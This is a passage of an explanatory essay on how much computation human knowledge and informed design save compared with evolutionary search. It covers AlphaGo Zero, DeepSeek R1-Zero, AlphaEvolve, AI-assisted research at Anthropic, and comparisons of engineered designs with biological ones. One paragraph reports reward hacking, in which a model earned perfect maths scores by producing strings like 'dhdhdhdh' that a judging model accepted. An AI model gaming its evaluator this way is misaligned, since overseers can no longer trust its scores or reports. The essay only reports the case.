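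Human examples had therefore saved at most a day of training, and may have limited how well the program played later. A larger version of AlphaGo Zero, trained for 40 days, won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which used much the same algorithm but also relied on human games and hand-designed features.

AlphaGo Zero could do without human examples because a computer can play millions of games of Go quickly and can always determine who won. It played against copies of itself, so the result of each game stayed informative. It also learned far more from a game than the result, because every move provided a correction, as every word does in pretraining. Before each move, it explored possible continuations with 1,600 simulations, then adjusted the network towards the moves they favoured.

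Silver and colleagues write that people built up their knowledge of Go over millions of games and thousands of years. Borrowing that knowledge saved little because a computer could repeat a search of that size in days. Few other subjects can be searched this quickly. To repeat the search behind a medical textbook, an engineer would need to have patients treated and wait to see which of them recovered.

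### Rewards alone, after 14.8 trillion tokens

In January 2025 DeepSeek seemed to show that language models could also do without human examples. It trained a model, R1-Zero, on problems in mathematics, programming and logic without worked solutions, rewarding only correct answers and a required format. The model's score on the AIME, a difficult American mathematics competition for school students, rose from 15.6 to 77.9 per cent. It also began to check its work and try other approaches without being explicitly taught to.

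Training took 10,400 steps with 512 answers each, or about 5.3 million answers. At one bit per answer, marking them right or wrong provided less than 700 kilobytes of information. Before these steps, the model had been trained on the 14.8 trillion tokens used for V3, which would provide over 5 terabytes at 3 bits each.

R1-Zero also needed the text to benefit from rewards. In training, it made 16 attempts at each question and the algorithm compared them with one another, so a question provided no information about correctness if every attempt was wrong. If each attempt has a 15.6 per cent chance of being right, 93 per cent of questions will have at least one right answer, compared with only about one in 6,000 if the chance is 1 in 100,000.

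*DeepSeek-R1* credits the large amount of mathematics and code in the pretraining text for the model's ability to produce plausible solutions that reinforcement learning could then select. Some of the web pages in that text also contained answers written by OpenAI's models, so R1-Zero may have benefited from OpenAI's training as well as from human writing.

### Can an imitator surpass the people it imitates?

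David Silver, first author of the AlphaGo Zero paper, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, argue in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025) that imitation has taken AI about as far as it can in mathematics, coding and science. They say that new theorems and technologies are by definition missing from existing human data, and that a model that imitates people also learns their mistakes. A model trained on the writing of 300 years ago would have reasoned about physics as Newton did, and would have needed experiments to get further. Silver and Sutton expect agents to learn mainly from the results of their own actions. Their example is AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind program that started with about 100,000 human proofs and generated a hundred million more by working with a proof checker.

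AlphaProof still started with human proofs. Silver's company, Ineffable Intelligence, plans to use reinforcement learning with no pretraining and no human data, according to *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, an announcement by its investor Sequoia Capital. If this produced general intelligence, it would show how much computation the task takes without human-written text.

Karpathy is sceptical after trying something similar at OpenAI, where he worked on an agent that was supposed to learn to operate web pages with a keyboard and mouse. Random typing and clicking earned rewards too rarely for it to learn anything. Developers now build such agents successfully, but they start from language models. Beren likewise thinks reinforcement learning works only on strong pretrained models, and says that before using it, developers often train the pretrained model to imitate examples similar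 to the tasks it will later practise.

Training a model to predict text can reward abilities that the text's authors lack. For example, an author can multiply two large primes and write down the product followed by the two factors. To predict those factors, a model would have to factorise the product, which the author may be unable to do. A model can also combine what it learned from a chemist with what it learned from a statistician. But rewarding an ability doesn't guarantee that training will produce it. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative essay, models that rely on human text will probably improve more slowly near the top of the human range, like a country that has caught up with richer ones and can no longer grow by copying them.

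A 2026 mathematical result rules out the stronger claim that systems which start from human text can't surpass people. In May, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's 1946 conjecture about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*, in The Decoder, reports that nine outside mathematicians verified the proof. The model can't have copied the answer, because mathematicians had failed to settle the question for 80 years.

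This proof doesn't show that imitation alone can produce such a result, since OpenAI also trains its models with reinforcement learning. Mathematics also resembles Go in that a computer can check the result, provided the proof is fully written out. For an essay or a business plan, the reward has to come from people or from another model, and a model in training can learn to exploit that judge's mistakes. Karpathy recalls a model whose mathematics scores suddenly became perfect because its solutions had turned into strings like "dhdhdhdh", which the judging model gave full marks.

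### Does the supply of text limit the shortcut?

Silver and Sutton say that developers have already used most of the high-quality data that could improve a strong model, or soon will. They don't estimate how much is left. Models can write more text themselves, but Karpathy warns that it has much less variety than it seems to. He says that ChatGPT has about three jokes, and that a model gets worse if it trains on too much of its own writing. AlphaProof avoided part of this problem because its proof checker could separate valid proofs from invalid ones, which added information the model lacked.

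A shortage of text would limit how much more models can learn from people, but it wouldn't take away what they have already learned. It would affect how much search human data avoids only if the text ran out before models matched people. That seems most likely for things people rarely write down. *DeepSeek-R1* points out that written solutions often leave out the checking and second thoughts behind them, and R1-Zero had to develop these by trial and error. Minecraft players didn't write down their keystrokes either, but OpenAI recovered them from video, and Baker and colleagues found that about 100 hours of play with recorded keystrokes would have been enough.

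## How much search is saved when changes are proposed by someone who understands the problem?

Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück showed in 1943 that mutations arise regardless of need. They grew many separate cultures of bacteria and then exposed each one to a virus. If the virus had prompted the bacteria to mutate, every culture should have contained a similar number of resistant cells. Most had few or none, but some had a great many, because a resistant mutant had arisen there by chance and multiplied before exposure to the virus.

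An engineer who changes a design usually has a reason. Suppose one in 1,000 random changes improves a system, compared with one in ten of an experienced engineer's changes. The engineer then needs 100 times fewer tests per improvement. The difference grows when several changes help only in combination, which is also when natural selection is most limited by its lack of foresight. If an improvement needs three such changes at once, random changes succeed once in a billion tries and the engineer's succeed once in a thousand, so understanding the problem reduces the number of tries by a factor of a million.

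These success rates are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Engineers have taken ideas for AI from brains, from their own experiments and, more recently, from language models. The evidence on how much search this saved varies widely in quality.

### How much did engineers copy from brains?

Around 1960 David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from single cells in cats' visual cortex, the part of the brain that first analyses what the eyes see. Some cells responded to an edge at one angle in one exact place. Others responded to an edge at the same angle anywhere within a small region, and Hubel and Wiesel suggested that these cells combine signals from several cells of the first kind.

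In 1980 the engineer Kunihiko Fukushima built this arrangement into the neocognitron, a network for recognising handwritten characters. One layer detects small patterns at every position, and the next responds if a pattern appears anywhere nearby, so the network can still recognise a character that has shifted slightly. Later layers repeat this with larger patterns. In 1989 Yann LeCun and colleagues used backpropagation to train a related network to read handwritten postcodes. It had about 65,000 connections but fewer than 10,000 separate parameters, because it applied the same small filters across the image, a design called a convolutional network. In 2012 a convolutional network named AlexNet won a major image-recognition competition by a wide margin, which did much to start the current boom in AI.

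Engineers took little from the cat's visual system beyond the idea of detecting small local patterns, tolerating small shifts, and repeating those steps. They didn't copy the strengths of any connections, the timing of nerve impulses, or the many connections that run from later visual areas back to earlier ones. LeCun's training method came from mathematics. Reusing the same filter across an image also departs from biology, since a brain has no obvious way to keep distant connections identical.

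A short idea can still save a lot of search. A layer that turns an image of 100 × 100 pixels into a map of the same size needs 100 million parameters if every pixel connects to every output, but only 25 if the same 5 × 5 filter applies everywhere. With a shared filter, the network doesn't have to learn separately what an edge looks like in each part of the image, so it can learn from fewer examples. Sharing doesn't reduce the work of training by the same factor of four million, because a gradient adjusts all the parameters at once.

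With temporal-difference learning, the algorithm came before the discovery in the brain. Richard Sutton published the method in 1988 as a way to learn predictions without waiting for the final outcome. After each step, the learner computes

error = r + γV′ − V

Here V is the learner's prediction of future reward before the step, V′ is its prediction afterwards, r is any reward it received during the step, and γ is a number at or slightly below 1 that gives less weight to later rewards. Suppose a game-playing program estimates its chance of winning at 50 per cent before a move and 70 per cent after it. With no reward yet and γ equal to 1, the error is 0.2, so the program raises its estimate for the earlier position. It can make a correction like this after every move, before the game's result is known.

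In the 1990s the neuroscientist Wolfram Schultz recorded from monkeys' dopamine neurons, which fired when the animals received unexpected juice. Once a monkey had learned that a signal preceded the juice, the neurons fired at the signal instead, and their activity dipped if no juice followed. In 1997 Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague pointed out that this pattern closely matches the error in the formula.

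The dopamine recordings therefore didn't save engineers any search for this algorithm, but they suggest that people can find some of evolution's solutions by thinking about the same problem. The two discoveries weren't fully independent, though, because Sutton and his colleague Andrew Barto had drawn on psychologists' theories of how animals learn from surprise.

### The Bitter Lesson

Sutton later became a prominent critic of building human insight into AI. In his 2019 essay *The Bitter Lesson*, he argued that researchers in chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision had repeatedly put their own knowledge into programs. This helped at first, but general methods that could use far more computation eventually overtook those programs. Deep Blue, for example, relied heavily on search when it beat the world chess champion in 1997, examining about 200 million positions per second.

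In 2020 Alexey Dosovitskiy and colleagues at Google applied the transformer, the design behind most language models, to images. It is built on far fewer assumptions about how images are organised than a convolutional network is. Trained on about 1.3 million images, it did worse than comparable convolutional networks, but trained on 300 million it did better. The idea behind convolutional networks, which came from cats' brains, had made up for a lack of data, and it lost its advantage once there was enough data and computation.

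Sutton's argument is good evidence against expecting a large saving from copying the brain in more detail, but weaker evidence against the value of insight in general. Backpropagation, temporal-difference learning and the transformer are also products of human thought, and they allowed programs to use more computation. Sutton objects to building in facts about a subject, such as good chess openings, not to designing better ways to learn. His examples also come from problems where enough computation became affordable within a few decades. We can't assume the same for a search on the scale of the evolution anchor. A method that reduced the computation needed by ten orders of magnitude would be worth having long before computers became ten orders of magnitude cheaper.

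### Evolving a network design or following a gradient to one

Engineers have used both evolution and gradients to choose a network's design, so architecture search provides a direct comparison. In 2018 Esteban Real and colleagues at Google evolved AmoebaNet, a family of image classifiers. They kept a population of 100 designs. At each step the program drew 25 at random, copied the best with one random change, trained the new network, and discarded the oldest in the population. They trained about 20,000 networks in all.

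In the same year, Hanxiao Liu, Karen Simonyan and Yiming Yang introduced DARTS, which replaces choices between designs with adjustable numbers. DARTS computes a weighted mixture of all eight possible operations for a connection, where a designer would have to pick one. The weights can change by small amounts, so they have a gradient, and the program trains them alongside the network's ordinary parameters. At the end it keeps the operations with the largest weights.

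The DARTS paper compared the methods on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten categories. One GPU-day is one chip running for a day.

| Method | GPU-days of search | Error |
|---|---|---|
| AmoebaNet (evolution) | 3,150 | 2.55% |
| DARTS (gradient) | 4 | 2.76% |
| ENAS (reinforcement learning with shared parameters) | 0.5 | 2.89% |
| Designs drawn at random, best one kept | 4 | 3.29% |

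DARTS took about 800 times less chip time than evolution, for a slightly worse result. Part of that ratio reflects the older, slower chips that Real's team used. More importantly, ENAS used even less chip time than DARTS, without a gradient over designs. In both ENAS and DARTS, all the candidate designs share one set of trained parameters, whereas Real's team trained each of its 20,000 networks separately. Most of the saving therefore seems to come from reusing earlier training, which an evolutionary search could also do.

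The random designs in the table came within a percentage point of the best result because people had already restricted the search to operations that work well on images, arranged in a sensible pattern. In 2019 Liam Li and Ameet Talwalkar reported an error of about 2.85 per cent from random search with shared parameters, almost as good as DARTS. People had used their knowledge to pick out the small region that evolution and gradient-based methods searched, so neither method had to find it.

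### How fast have people's ideas reduced computation?

Algorithmic progress means that better methods, rather than better chips, reduce the computation needed to reach a fixed level of performance. The size of this reduction is the closest thing to a direct measurement of how much computation designers' ideas save.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* recounts that Cotra's main source for the rate of algorithmic progress in her 2020 forecast was a study by Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown. They found that the best method of 2019 matched AlexNet's 2012 performance with 44 times less computation, an improvement of about 1.7-fold a year. Cotra assumed slower progress, about 1.3-fold a year, because she reasoned that researchers could aim directly at a narrow benchmark like this one but not at a transformative system that nobody had yet built.

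The research group Epoch AI later estimated the actual rate at about threefold a year. Over ten years, 1.3-fold annual progress reduces the computation needed by a factor of 14, while threefold progress reduces it by a factor of 59,000. *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* attributes the error mainly to AlexNet's task being easy, which meant researchers had already found the most accessible improvements. Measured rates can differ by an order of magnitude depending on the difficulty of the task.

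Efficiency gains from better algorithms may also depend on how much computation the developer has. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) estimates that developers who kept scaling up to the largest training runs saw efficiency improve by a factor of tens of thousands, while developers of small models saw gains much closer to those from better hardware. Two innovations mattered much more at large scale. One was the switch to transformers from LSTMs, an older design that processes text one token at a time. The other was a better way of dividing computation between making a network larger and training it on more text.

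Suppose that a new design saves a factor of 10 at 10¹⁸ FLOP and that the saving grows tenfold with every thousandfold increase in computation. At 10²⁴ FLOP it saves a factor of 1,000. A researcher who tested the design only on small networks would see only the smaller saving and might abandon it. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* concludes that limits on computation can therefore prevent people from discovering improvements as well as using them.

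By contrast, an earlier statistical analysis, *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), tested models in which innovations change how quickly performance improves with scale and found the effect negligible. One such model predicted results outside the data used to fit it about as poorly as models with no algorithmic progress. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) assumes in its main estimate that an innovation reduces the computation needed by the same factor at every scale, though it acknowledges that this could be wrong. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) regards the newer evidence for scale dependence as conclusive. It also considers an extreme case in which better algorithms bring no benefit until developers have enough computation to exploit them.

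If the newer finding is right, the Bitter Lesson and the value of insight are partly the same observation, because the ideas that saved the most were the ones that made additional computation more useful. No single factor would then describe how much an idea saves, and a factor measured on one generation of models may not apply to a much larger or smaller search.

### A language model as the source of mutations

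Language models can now make the informed changes themselves, inside a search that otherwise resembles natural selection. Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaEvolve*, describe a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A person first supplies a working program, which can be very crude, marks the parts that may change, and writes a second program that scores the results. AlphaEvolve then repeats the following loop:

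1. It draws a parent program from a database of earlier attempts, along with a few others as inspiration.
2. It assembles a prompt that contains these programs, their scores, and any background the user has provided, such as equations or research papers.
3. A language model reads the prompt and writes specific edits to the parent's code.
4. AlphaEvolve applies the edits to produce a child program.
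5. It runs and scores the child, starting with easy tests so that bad programs fail early.
6. It stores the child and its scores in the database, which keeps a variety of programs as well as the best ones.

*Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) describes the language model as mutating programs and the scoring program as the fitness function. These mutations arise differently from those in nature. In an illustrative run on an image classifier, the model writes that a network with only three blocks is small, adds more blocks, and replaces the training method with one it describes as usually better. A random edit to the same file would most likely stop it from running.

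AlphaEvolve found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than the best previous method of this kind, which dated from 1969. It found the method by making 15 successive changes to a standard optimisation program. On more than 50 other mathematical problems, it matched the best known construction in about 75 per cent of cases and beat it in about 20 per cent. It also sped up an important part of the software that trains Gemini, Google's language model, by 23 per cent, which shortened training by 1 per cent. The optimisation took AlphaEvolve days instead of the months engineers would have needed.

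AlphaEvolve's predecessor, FunSearch, used millions of proposals from small language models, while AlphaEvolve typically needs thousands from much stronger ones. Davis, a computer scientist at New York University who reviewed both systems, considers the basic idea the same, with significant technical extensions. The roughly thousandfold drop in proposals can't be attributed to the stronger models alone, because AlphaEvolve also uses fuller prompts and can change whole files instead of one short function.

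Novikov and colleagues removed parts of the system one at a time. On matrix multiplication, results got worse when they used only a small language model, left the background out of the prompts, stopped the system from improving its own prompts, or let it change only one part of the program. Results also got worse without evolution, when the model always started from the original program instead of building on its best attempts. Removing evolution or the background also hurt results on a second problem, finding how many equal spheres can touch a central one. Even with a strong model, then, understanding didn't replace trial and selection.

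None of these tests replaced the language model with random edits, the comparison that would show how much search is saved by understanding the problem. Programmers had earlier evolved code using random edits, usually limited by handwritten rules, but they worked on different and mostly simpler problems.

### From thousands of proposals to 150

Lange, Imajuku and Cetin (2025) designed *ShinkaEvolve* to need even fewer proposals. One test problem was to fit 26 circles into a square without overlap, making the sum of their radii as large as possible. ShinkaEvolve beat AlphaEvolve's solution after trying 150 programs, while earlier systems typically needed thousands.

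Much of the gain came from avoiding wasted tests. ShinkaEvolve compares each new program with the existing ones and rejects it before running it if it is nearly identical to one of them. This helped substantially, but asking a second language model whether a program was new added little. The choice of which program to modify also mattered. Always modifying the best program gave fast early progress that soon levelled off, while never building on earlier results did worst. The most successful rule favoured good programs that had few descendants so far.

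The 150 attempts were programs, however, and each program tried many arrangements of circles when it ran. The winning program placed the circles in a spiral, improved their positions with a gradient method, and used simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse arrangement to escape a dead end. People had invented both techniques decades earlier, so the language model only had to choose and combine them. A search that also had to invent them would have needed far more than 150 attempts.

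Needing fewer proposals matters most when each test takes a lot of compute. In another experiment, Lange and colleagues evolved a formula that helps spread a language model's work evenly among its specialised parts. Each test meant training a small model on 2 billion tokens, which takes about 10¹⁸ FLOP at 6 FLOP per token for each of its 82 million active parameters. This limited them to 30 tests. The resulting formula still did better than a widely used one when they trained a much larger model.

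An informed proposer can also narrow a search too much by favouring ideas that already look sensible. Random mutation is wasteful, but it doesn't have this bias. When ShinkaEvolve started from strong solutions to programming-contest problems, it improved the scores by an average of 2.3 per cent but stayed close to its starting methods, even though there was a lot of room for improvement, judging by the best human entries.

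Later systems have made this kind of search easier to reproduce. *CodeEvolve* (2025, revised March 2026) matches or beats AlphaEvolve's published results on five of nine benchmarks using models that anyone can download. With equal budgets, it did better than ShinkaEvolve and another open system on six of nine problems. These are gains over other searches guided by language models, so they add no evidence about the gap between guided and blind search.

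### AI systems that do AI research

Language models also propose and test changes to AI in ordinary research, without a fixed evolutionary loop. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, began publishing estimates of this in September 2026 in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. According to KSL's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*, Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from around 1 per cent about six months earlier. It collaborated with people on more than 90 per cent of the work and was fully autonomous in none of it. The estimate relies on ratings by Anthropic's own models and doesn't measure how much more productive Claude made the work.

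METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) looked at productivity more directly. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks examining data from inside the company. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), METR found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed about 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI assistance. The estimate ranged from 1.1-fold to 2.9-fold depending on the analysis, and fell to 1.4-fold when METR included other companies' models. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check METR's reasoning.

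Better proposals speed up research only if someone can test them. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model in which

progress ∝ labour^0.55 × computation^0.45

Labour includes the work of people and AI, and computation means what the company spends on experiments. If AI multiplies labour by five and computation stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 5^0.55, or 2.4. If computation also grows fivefold, progress speeds up fivefold. Tadepalli argues that a company with more productive researchers has good reason to buy more computation for them, and that counting the growth in computation separately reduces AI's share of the acceleration to below half.

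The exponents are assumptions, and people disagree about how far labour can replace experiments. In *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, Redwood Research guesses that research labour would have to become five times faster to double overall progress, and reports that another group's forecasting model implies about eight times. Anthropic's own estimate implied nearer forty times. If Anthropic's estimate is right, testing is such a bottleneck that even a very large supply of good ideas would save little search.

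The quality of the ideas is harder to measure than their quantity. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that models reproduced the results of about 20 per cent of the papers in one benchmark in 2024 and nearly all of them fifteen months later. But reproducing a result requires less judgement than choosing what to try. BeInCrypto's *Anthropic Admits AI Is Learning to Build Better AI Faster Than Expected* describes a test in which a model saw the record of a research session up to the point where the researcher made a mistake. Anthropic's Mythos Preview model chose a better next step 64 per cent of the time, compared with 51 per cent for a model from November 2025. Because the test used only these moments, it doesn't show that the model has better judgement than researchers overall. Anthropic says Claude has not yet shown that it can choose which problems matter most.

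### Is the saving real, or has it only moved?

A good proposal needs fewer tests because the proposer already knows something, and acquiring that knowledge took work that the count of tests leaves out. For human researchers, a rough calculation gives an idea of how much. If 100,000 people each worked on AI and related fields for ten years, or 3 × 10⁸ seconds, and a brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, then

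10⁵ people × 3 × 10⁸ seconds × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s = 3 × 10²⁸ FLOP.

Like the earlier estimate for all human thought, this estimate of the researchers' thinking is only illustrative, and it leaves out the mathematicians and chip designers whose work AI depends on. It is about 100,000 times the computation that trained GPT-3, so the researchers' thinking would be by far the largest part of the total for a single model, but it is still twelve and a half orders of magnitude below the evolution anchor. Someone who counts all of it can therefore believe in a discount of up to about twelve orders of magnitude, but not twenty.

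Also counting the evolution of the researchers' brains would add the whole evolution anchor to the engineers' total, so engineered search could not, by definition, take less computation than evolution. As with human-written text, a forecast of how much computation engineers still need can leave out work already done, but a comparison of informed and blind search as methods should include at least the research.

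The same question arises for language models. Their knowledge comes largely from human text, so it overlaps with the borrowed search that training on text provides. Suppose a model with 100 billion active parameters writes 5,000 tokens to propose one change. At 2 FLOP per parameter for each token, that takes 10¹⁵ FLOP. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much compute a test takes. Novikov and colleagues say AlphaEvolve can use about 100 compute-hours to evaluate one program. On a chip that performs 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, that is 3.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, so the proposal adds almost nothing to the total, and avoiding a single bad test saves enough compute for tens of thousands of proposals.

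For the average animal in the evolution anchor, the comparison favors random mutation. By the earlier breakdown, its life took about 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the computation for one proposal from the language model could instead have tested 100,000 random mutants. To justify that computation, the proposal would have to be at least 100,000 times as likely to be useful as a random mutation. Blind mutation is a sensible way to search when each test takes so little computation, and understanding is worth the extra computation mainly when each test means training a large network.

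The compute used to train the model also counts. If training took 10²⁶ FLOP and the model made only a thousand proposals, it would add 10²³ FLOP to each. Spread over 10¹² uses, it adds 10¹⁴ FLOP to each, a tenth of what writing the proposal takes. Most of the saving comes from this reuse, because the same knowledge can inform any number of later searches. A genome's ability to produce useful mutations also carries over to later generations, but only within its own lineage.

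The sample counts don't include the work people still do in these searches. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts who used AlphaEvolve for mathematics spent many months working out which goals and constraints would lead it to valid solutions. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a thousand hours of one expert's thinking comes to 3.6 × 10²¹ FLOP, equal to 3.6 million of the proposals described above. AlphaEvolve typically needs only thousands of proposals.

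## Have engineers beaten evolution at other design problems?

Evolution and engineers have both produced solutions to many of the same problems outside computing, such as flying, pumping blood and detecting light. The engineered solutions mostly aren't better, at least when measured by energy or mass, though one might expect them to be if designers generally do better than natural selection.

Cotra's project used an informal comparison called *How Much Worse are Human Engineered Artifacts than Evolution* to help judge how much computation a human-level AI would need per second. Scott Alexander's *Biological Anchors* (2022) credits it to Paul Christiano, an AI researcher whom Cotra's *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (2020) names as a technical adviser. The comparison is undated, but its newest link is to an August 2018 article, so its figures describe the technology of about that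 time.

Christiano concludes that human artefacts typically need 100 to 1,000 times as much energy or mass as their biological counterparts for the same performance. Making them costs a further 100 to 10,000 times as much. His summary gives these ratios:

| Artefact | Measure | Compared with biology |
|---|---|---|
| Dialysis machine | Energy used | 1,000 times worse |
| Artificial heart | Energy used | 10 to 100 times worse |
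| Solar panel | Share of sunlight captured | 10 times better |
| Solar panel | Time to repay its cost | 10,000 times worse |
| Chemical energy storage | Time to repay its cost | 100 times worse |
| V100 (an Nvidia AI chip) | Computation per unit of energy | 10 to 100 times worse |
| V100 | Energy cost of manufacture | 10,000 times worse |
| Camera sensor | Overall performance for a given power | 1,000 to 10,000 times worse |
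| Locomotion | Energy used | 100 times worse |

### Panels, organs, cameras and chips

To compare manufacturing costs, Christiano converts prices into energy at 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, so a $3,000 chip counts as 60,000 kilowatt-hours, even though energy is usually less than half of what a manufacturer spends. For living tissue, he counts little more than the energy in its fat and protein. He thinks this method could make evolution look up to about ten times more efficient than it is.

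For solar power, he takes a price of $1 per watt, which converts to 20 kilowatt-hours per watt. A panel has to run at full power for 20,000 hours to produce that much energy, or about 11 years at five hours of strong sun a day. The fastest-growing water plants double in size in about half a day, roughly 8,000 times faster than the panel produces the energy equivalent of its price.

His figure for weight is wrong because he treats a panel of 60 cells, each 156 millimetres square, as covering 10 square metres, when it covers about 1.5. With the right area, a rooftop panel weighs 250 to 600 times as much as the same area of rice leaf, not 50 times. But rooftop panels don't need to be light, and the gap is much smaller when engineers try to save weight. AI Impacts' *Energy efficiency of Airbus Zephyr S* (2022) gives figures for the solar sheets on an unmanned aircraft that imply a weight of about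 230 grams per square metre, or 5 to 12 times that of a rice leaf.

A dialysis machine averages about 170 watts over the week, and Christiano guesses that kidneys use half a watt because they make up about 0.5 per cent of the body's mass. But kidneys are unusually active, and physiologists generally put their share of the body's resting energy use at 7 to 10 per cent, or 6 to 8 watts. That would reduce the gap from several hundredfold to about 25-fold. For artificial hearts, he compares a 6-kilogram pump with a natural heart of 0.3 kilograms, and finds that the pump draws well under 50 watts while the heart uses 2.5.

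The camera sensor he uses, from 2003, needs about ten times the power of a human eye, responds about ten times more slowly, and is about 100 times less precise. He multiplies these to get a factor of 10,000, then lowers it somewhat because the published figures for the eye describe its best performance in each respect. For example, the eye sees fine detail only in the centre of its field of view, while a sensor has the same resolution everywhere.

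For processors, he estimates that a V100 performs 50 trillion operations per second on 300 watts and a brain performs 1,000 trillion on 20 watts, making the brain 300 times more efficient. He reduces this to about 30 times, partly because the chip works with more precise numbers than a brain probably needs. By Nvidia's specifications, its newer H100, from 2022, performs three to four times as many 16-bit operations per joule as the V100, which would reduce the gap to about tenfold.

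The larger uncertainty is about how much computation the brain does. Alexander reports an estimated range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP/s. At the bottom of that range, the brain is only 3 times as efficient as a V100 in Christiano's unadjusted comparison, and at the top it is 30,000 times as efficient.

Some entries in the summary table also disagree with the calculations behind them. Christiano calculates a gap of nearly 2,000-fold for energy storage, but the table lists 100-fold. For chip manufacturing, he calculates a millionfold gap and adjusts it to 100,000, but the table lists 10,000. The locomotion entry has no full calculation, only notes such as that a 20-kilogram robot arm lifts 5 kilograms while a 4-kilogram human arm lifts 20. The comparison supports the claim that biology is usually more efficient, but most of the ratios could easily be wrong by a factor of ten.

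### Is an albatross better than a jumbo jet?

Flight has been studied more carefully. AI Impacts' *How energy efficient are human-engineered flight designs relative to natural ones?* (2020) compares two animals with nine machines on two measures. The first is how far each can travel on a given amount of energy. The second is that distance multiplied by the flyer's mass, which gives heavy aircraft credit for moving more weight.

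| Flyer | Mass × distance per energy (kg·m/J) | Distance per energy (m/kJ) |
|---|---|---|
| Wandering albatross | 2.2 | 240 |
| Boeing 747-400 | 0.61 | 0.0021 |
| P-51 Mustang (Second World War fighter) | 0.38 | 0.083 |
| Gossamer Albatross (pedal-powered aircraft) | 0.32 | 3.3 |
| Monarch butterfly | 0.21 | 350,000 |
| Spirit of Butts' Farm (model aeroplane) | 0.12 | 32 |
| Wright Flyer | 0.042 | 0.13 |

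On distance alone, the monarch beats the best machine by a factor of 3,000 to 20,000, mostly because it weighs only 0.6 grams, though the monarch figures are very rough estimates. When mass is also counted, the 747 beats the monarch, and the albatross beats the 747 by a factor of only 2 to 8. Katja Grace's *Flights of wonder* (2020) sums up the study with "Evolution mostly won."

A little physics explains why the second measure varies so much less. In level flight, lift equals weight and the engine or muscles have to overcome drag, so

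mass × distance / energy = η × (L/D) / g

Here η is the share of the fuel's energy that goes into pushing the flyer forwards, L/D is the ratio of lift to drag, and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. Mass no longer appears on the right. For a 747, typical values of 0.35 for η and 17 for L/D give 0.61, matching AI Impacts' figure. An albatross has an L/D of about 20, but muscles turn at most about a quarter of food energy into work, so in still air it should score no more than about 0.5. The rest of its measured 2.2 probably comes from the wind. Albatrosses are very good at exploiting wind, and the study doesn't count the energy they get from it as energy used.

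The score of a later entry, the solar-powered Zephyr S, depends heavily on which energy is counted. AI Impacts gives it 111.7, some 50 times the albatross's score, by dividing a 26-day flight of 56,000 kilometres by the energy in one full battery. But the sun recharged the battery every day, and counting 26 charges reduces the score to about 4. The true figure is lower still, because sunlight also drove the motors directly during the day. If sunlight were treated as free, as the study treats wind, the aircraft would use no energy and its score would be infinite.

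None of these flyers evolved or was built purely to save energy. An albatross also has to lay eggs and catch squid, and a 747 has to carry hundreds of people at around 900 kilometres per hour. Engineers can far exceed biology on speed, load and altitude without coming close to a butterfly's energy efficiency.

### Worse objects, found much sooner

We can also compare the time and effort needed to find these designs. Insects began to fly more than 300 million years ago. The Wright brothers tested about 200 small model wings in a wind tunnel in 1901 and flew two years later. Their Flyer was about 50 times less efficient than an albatross on the measure that includes mass. Within four decades, the Mustang was about six times less efficient than an albatross.

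We would expect this pattern if engineers searched much faster than evolution but usually stopped early. A company sells an aeroplane once it is good enough, while selection can keep removing small inefficiencies for as long as they affect survival. Inefficient products do reduce the discount, but being a hundred times less efficient reduces it by only two orders of magnitude.

But these examples can't show how much less search engineers need than evolution does. Nobody has estimated how many lifetimes of selection went into the albatross's wing. The Wrights could also watch birds, so they already knew that flight was possible and roughly what a wing looked like.

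### Enzymes by selection and by design

Enzymes, the proteins that speed up chemical reactions in cells, allow a closer comparison because chemists both breed and design them. In directed evolution, chemists mutate the gene for an enzyme, have microbes make the variants, measure how well each one works, and repeat with the best. This works like natural selection, except that chemists select for an explicit objective and the enzyme doesn't have to keep an organism alive.

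In *Complete computational design of high-efficiency Kemp elimination enzymes* (2025), Listov, Vos and colleagues tried to design efficient enzymes without repeated rounds of mutation and screening. They chose a reaction for which no natural enzyme is known to have evolved. Earlier computer-designed enzymes for this reaction had scored between 1 and 420 on a standard measure of catalytic efficiency, and needed repeated mutation and screening to reach the median for natural enzymes, about 100,000. The team assembled thousands of protein backbones on a computer, fitted an active site (the pocket where the reaction happens) into each, and filtered the resulting millions of designs by calculated energy and other criteria.

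| Stage | Variants tested in the laboratory | Best efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| First designs | 73 | 210 |
| Redesigned active sites | 18 | 12,700 |
| Single changes to the best design | 2 | 123,000 |

It therefore took 93 laboratory tests to reach the level of a typical natural enzyme. Directed evolution often screens thousands of mutants over several rounds. A hypothetical project with ten rounds of 1,000 mutants would need about 100 times as many tests as design did.

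However, part of the search had only moved from the laboratory to the computer. The computer evaluated millions of candidates, far more than most laboratories could, but each calculation took far fewer resources than making and measuring a protein. The designs also depended on evolved proteins. Their backbones combined fragments of five natural proteins, and the program that stabilised them used patterns in related natural sequences. When the team skipped the step that recombined fragments and started from 1,072 whole natural proteins instead, the best result was about 2,000.

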